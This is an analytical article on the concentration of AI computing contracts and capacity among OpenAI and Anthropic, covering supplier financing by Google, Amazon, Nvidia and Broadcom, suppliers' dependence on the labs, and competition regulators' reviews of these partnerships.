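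AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $1.57 trillion of signed contracts for AI computing. OpenAI has $730.4 billion of that total and Anthropic has $671.5 billion, together about 89%. Microsoft is third with $70.9 billion and Meta is fourth with $65.2 billion.

The ledger's main entries agree with other sources. Bernstein's Moerdler gives values for OpenAI's contracts with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon that add up to $688 billion, and AIStockWire lists another $42.4 billion for CoreWeave and Cerebras. The ledger's total for Anthropic includes the three cloud minimums from its prospectus. That total is lower than the prospectus's $900.9 billion mainly because the ledger leaves out data center leases to avoid counting the same capacity twice.

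The 89% figure depends heavily on what companies disclose and how deals are counted. The ledger includes "up to" deals at their maximum value. If it included only contracts marked as non-cancelable, Anthropic's share would be 100%, because no other buyer has published such terms.

A share of contracts also leaves out chips that companies own and use themselves, such as those in the data centers Google builds for its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have a smaller share of cloud companies' whole backlogs, which include ordinary business customers. In spring 2026, the two labs made up just over half of the $2 trillion total, according to Parekh's *Anthropic & OpemAI > half of $2 trillion in Cloud Co backlogs*.

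Another rough comparison shows that 89% is far from being a share of future compute. If the two labs' $1.4 trillion of contracts run for seven years on average, they pay for about $200 billion of computing a year, or 16 GW at the middle of Amodei's price range. The five largest hyperscalers expect to invest about $2.1 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone, which could build up to 55 GW at $38 billion per gigawatt. Some of that capacity will serve the labs' contracts, and the labs will sign more, but plenty is left for others.

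Epoch AI measures concentration by compute in use, which includes research, training and inference. The table gives its estimates for five leading developers in December 2025. The last column shows each median as a share of 16 million H100e, Epoch AI's main estimate of the AI compute in operation worldwide.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
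| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. Epoch AI reached the total of 16 million by assuming that chips start running about three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers used about half. The five developers therefore probably used less than half.

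The ranking of developers by compute is also uncertain. OpenAI has disclosed its power capacity, but Google and Meta don't publish how they divide their chips between their AI labs and other businesses. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, and about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business. DeepMind could have had more compute than OpenAI.

The rest of the world's AI compute runs smaller developers' models, open models, and systems for video, biology, robotics and recommendations. Some of it runs the leading labs' models but doesn't effectively belong to those labs. For example, Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, which it runs on its own machines, and Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has received no share of that revenue since April 2026.

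### From a fifth to four-fifths

In Epoch AI's example, where two labs quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. If it starts at 20%, after t years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles to 40% in about two and a half years and passes 80% just before the end of the fifth year. Small changes in the growth rates make a large difference to these figures.

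| Labs' compute grows | World total grows | Time for the share to double | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.4 years | 84% |
| 3.5-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 4.5 years | 43% |
| 3-fold a year | 3-fold a year | Never | 20% |
| 4-fold a year | 2.5-fold a year | 1.5 years | Impossible: the labs would need every chip in the fourth year |

The trend in the first row can't continue for long either. In its fifth year, everyone else's compute would grow by only 28% while the world total tripled. In the sixth, the labs would need more chips than would exist.

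The forecasts for 2026 imply even faster concentration than Epoch AI's example. If OpenAI and Anthropic each reach 5–6 GW by the end of the year and the world total triples, their combined share will rise from 18% to nearly 30%. But if the total triples again in 2027, the 12 GW OpenAI plans to have by the end of that year would keep its own share at about 15%, the same as a year earlier.

Limited chip supply could stop the labs or help them. If chip production slows, a lab can keep growing at its usual rate only by outbidding other customers, and the cloud companies choose whom to serve. Lichtenberg (2026) notes Anthropic's warning, in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, that its cloud providers may put their own needs, or those of competitors they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

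Google has the most room to expand its own lab's compute, because it could assign more of its chips to DeepMind as contracts with outside customers end. Meta has been renting compute in addition to what it owns. SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic but planned to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents, more than twice what its lab used at the end of 2025.

Open models spread compute more widely, because any company can run them on any chips it can rent. Demand for open models may be surging, according to Epoch AI, and every customer who switches to them takes inference away from the two labs.

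Slower revenue growth is the most immediate threat. Epoch AI wrote its forecast in May 2026, when Anthropic's revenue run rate had just tripled in a quarter. By autumn, OpenAI's had gone two months without growing. A lab whose revenue is flat can still take a larger share of the world's compute, but only with money from investors or suppliers.

### Suppliers as shareholders

Many of the companies that sell compute to Anthropic also own part of it. After the IPO, Amazon held 14.6% and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $33 billion, including $10 billion at the IPO. Amazon invested much earlier, and its notes from 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, compared with the IPO price of $83, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly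 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

Seven suppliers agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its IPO. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC the rest. The $26 billion is more than a fifth of the $117 billion that Anthropic expected to keep from the IPO and the sale to suppliers combined, according to Zinner (2026), *Anthropic After the IPO*. The suppliers' shares carry no votes, so the suppliers' influence comes mainly from their contracts and the compute they control.

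Some of the suppliers' money comes with conditions. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's funding depends partly on how much capacity arrives. Anthropic blacked out the targets. Zinner reports that Anthropic could still request $20 billion from Google shortly before the IPO, and that Google's share purchase reduced this to $10 billion. When sales disappoint, a lab with fixed commitments most needs outside funding, but funding that depends on revenue is hardest to get.

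Nvidia owns shares in Anthropic, put $30 billion into OpenAI, and guaranteed part of OpenAI's rent in Ohio. In August 2026, it announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI construction and help customers pay for its chips, according to 杨's *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底*.

In a simplified example of such an arrangement, Google buys $1 of new Anthropic shares, Anthropic spends the dollar on Google's cloud, and providing the compute costs Google 60 cents.

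| Step | Google's cash | Anthropic's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Google buys new shares | −$1.00 | +$1.00 |
| Anthropic rents compute from Google | +$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Google pays for chips, buildings and power | −$0.60 | – |
| Total | −$0.60 | $0 |

Google now reports $1 of cloud revenue and owns $1 of Anthropic shares. Anthropic has used $1 of compute, and no customer has paid for any of it. If the shares become worthless, Google loses 60 cents, not the full dollar it announced.

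But during a shortage, the compute costs Google more than 60 cents, because it could have sold the same hours to someone else for $1. Google is therefore betting more when compute is scarce than when its machines would otherwise sit idle.

### Broadcom's notes and guarantees

Broadcom's arrangement with Anthropic goes further than the others. In April 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic committed to $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Broadcom agreed to lend it up to $42 billion, about a third of the rent, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*.

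Anthropic can give Broadcom notes in place of rent, but it never receives the $42 billion in cash. Broadcom may later be able to convert the notes into shares. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement, and that each quarter's interest is added to the debt. After three years, $1 of rent paid this way would become a debt of about $1.31 at the lower rate and $1.47 at the higher one.

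Other lenders finance the chips. On October 26, 2026, three banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. The banks are arranging the senior debt, which is repaid first in a default. Broadcom promises in *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) to support the equipment's resale value up to the amount of the senior debt. Two sources put that amount at about $43.5 billion, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. The remaining $19.5 billion or so of the financing does not have this protection.

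Suppose Anthropic stopped paying soon after the equipment arrived, and the lenders could recover only $30 billion by selling it. The senior lenders would take all of that, and Broadcom would pay them the remaining $13.5 billion they were owed. The junior lenders would lose $19.5 billion. If the new company had spent the full $63 billion on Broadcom's products, Broadcom would still have $49.5 billion of it after paying the guarantee.

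Broadcom had already guaranteed up to $29 billion in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic. The notes, the two guarantees and the roughly $1 billion of shares Broadcom bought in November bring its maximum exposure to about $115 billion, as much as it expects to earn from AI chips in its 2027 fiscal year. The actual exposure should stay well below that, because Anthropic might not use all the notes, the debt owed to the lenders will shrink as Anthropic pays rent, and the used chips will be worth something. But the rating agency Moody's warned that the risk to Broadcom would rise if it made several such deals in quick succession, KSL reports.

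### Whose money, and whose judgment?

Skeptics argue that these arrangements make commitments weak evidence of demand. If a supplier lends a lab the money to buy its chips, a large contract shows that the supplier wants to sell them, but gives little evidence about whether anyone wants the lab's models.

Amazon and Google invested about $41 billion in Anthropic before its IPO, enough to cover all of the roughly $28.5 billion Anthropic spent on compute from 2023 to September 2026.

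By 2026, though, Anthropic no longer needed its suppliers to cover its current compute bill. In the first nine months of the year, it had $33.2 billion of revenue and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure. Some of that revenue came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are customers as well as suppliers, but Anthropic's five largest customers together provided only about a quarter of it.

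Supplier money also amounts to less than 9% of the $900.9 billion in signed commitments. It totals $78 billion, made up of $26 billion of shares, $42 billion of notes and $10 billion still available from Google. The guarantees cover more, but they pay out only if something goes wrong. Anthropic will have to find most of the money elsewhere, mainly from customers.

Defenders of the deals reply that suppliers know more than other investors and are risking their own money. The suppliers do have good information. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic made 11% of its sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces in 2023 and 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic told investors that these sales give the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". Google could therefore see much of Anthropic's business before it invested another $10 billion.

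But suppliers have reasons to invest even if they doubt that the shares are worth the price. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the seven buyers agreed to spend $26 billion at whatever price the IPO set. Large IPO investors sometimes do that, but it suggests these buyers cared about more than the return on the shares. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, told Reuters that Nvidia was using its balance sheet to support chip sales and that "Broadcom is having to follow suit". If a company lends to avoid losing a customer to a competitor, the loan is weaker evidence of how much demand it expects.

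Lenders provide better evidence because they have no chips to sell. Broadcom protected more than 80% of the debt in its earlier deal and 69% in the $63 billion deal, so lenders took on a larger share of the risk, on a much larger sum. They may have wanted a higher interest rate in return, but they were still willing to risk about $19.5 billion on Anthropic paying its rent and on the value of used chips.

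OpenAI's Ohio leases are weaker evidence by this test because they rest partly on a guarantee from Nvidia, which will also supply the hardware. They are evidence of what Nvidia believes about demand and how much it wants the sale, more than of what independent lenders believe about OpenAI.

When a strong supplier finances a contract, a forecaster should therefore raise the probability of delivery but give the contract less weight as evidence of what customers will buy. Supplier financing also links risks that would otherwise be separate. If Anthropic's sales collapsed, Broadcom would lose orders, have to pay on its guarantees, and hold notes and shares of little value, at about the same time.

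### Suppliers that depend on one or two labs

Some suppliers depend on the labs as much as the labs depend on them for chips. Cape Fear Advisors divided the average yearly value of Anthropic's commitment to each supplier by that supplier's annual revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | About 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
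| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

Nscale, a young British cloud company, has signed a contract with yearly payments of about 23 times its past annual revenue, so nearly all of its planned growth depends on one customer. Even Akamai, an established internet company, expects about $1.66 billion a year from Anthropic. Such ratios compare future payments with past revenue, so they will fall if the suppliers find other customers.

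Broadcom is growing more dependent on Anthropic. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in March 2026 that Broadcom would get $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic that year and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The second figure is more than a third of the $115 billion of AI chip sales that Broadcom projects for fiscal 2027. Broadcom expects to double those sales to $230 billion in fiscal 2028, which would be hard if Anthropic stopped expanding.

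Oracle similarly relies on OpenAI for about 45% of its contracted future revenue. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that AI financing is "quite a concentrated bet right now on two companies".

Investors seem to agree. On October 8, 2026, when OpenAI's reported annualized revenue dropped from about $70 billion to $50 billion, CoreWeave's shares fell as much as 8%, Oracle's 6%, Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The drop in reported revenue was only a difference in accounting, so a real fall in sales would presumably hurt suppliers far more.

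Amazon is unusual in having more at stake in Anthropic as an investor than as a supplier. At the end of September it valued its Anthropic holdings at $238.7 billion, more than twice the $110 billion Anthropic must spend with Amazon by 2036. If Anthropic struggled to pay, Amazon would have a strong reason to accept lower or later payments, since forcing the company into bankruptcy could destroy that investment.

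The differences in the table also affect who would get the chips if a lab failed. The largest cloud companies could use the chips themselves, but Nscale and Oracle would need a new tenant quickly. The most likely tenants for so much capacity are the other leading labs and the largest cloud companies, so one lab's failure could leave compute even more concentrated.

### What competition authorities have found

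The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, began studying these relationships in January 2024. Its staff published a report in January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes, rights to shares of revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to be an exclusive supplier. The labs had agreed to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, which the staff called circular spending.

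The staff warned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and skilled engineers, make it expensive for a lab to change suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. The report did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same three partnerships but didn't open a full investigation into any of them. In 2024 it decided that Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic did not qualify for review under its merger rules. In March 2025 it reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. These decisions were about the regulator's powers, so they don't show that the partnerships are good for competition.

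In its case against Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It dropped the idea in March 2025 because a ban on such investments could have unintended effects on a fast-changing industry, and asked instead for advance notice of future investments. A forced sale could have reduced Google's influence over a competitor, but it could also have deprived that competitor of a major source of money for compute.

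Anthropic's 2026 filings partly test the FTC staff's concerns. The risk that a lab would become tied to a single supplier looks smaller, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed with many suppliers. The concern about sensitive information looks more serious now that so much of Anthropic's revenue passes through its competitors' marketplaces. Anthropic told investors that its ties to Amazon, Google and Microsoft create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Khan, who has since left the FTC, said in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports.

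Outsiders can follow only some of these ties. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' 2026 filings and found 18 relationships, but the two companies named each other in only four of them. Anthropic's list of main shareholders and related parties covers only voting shares, so it leaves out suppliers whose holdings are worth more than $100 billion.
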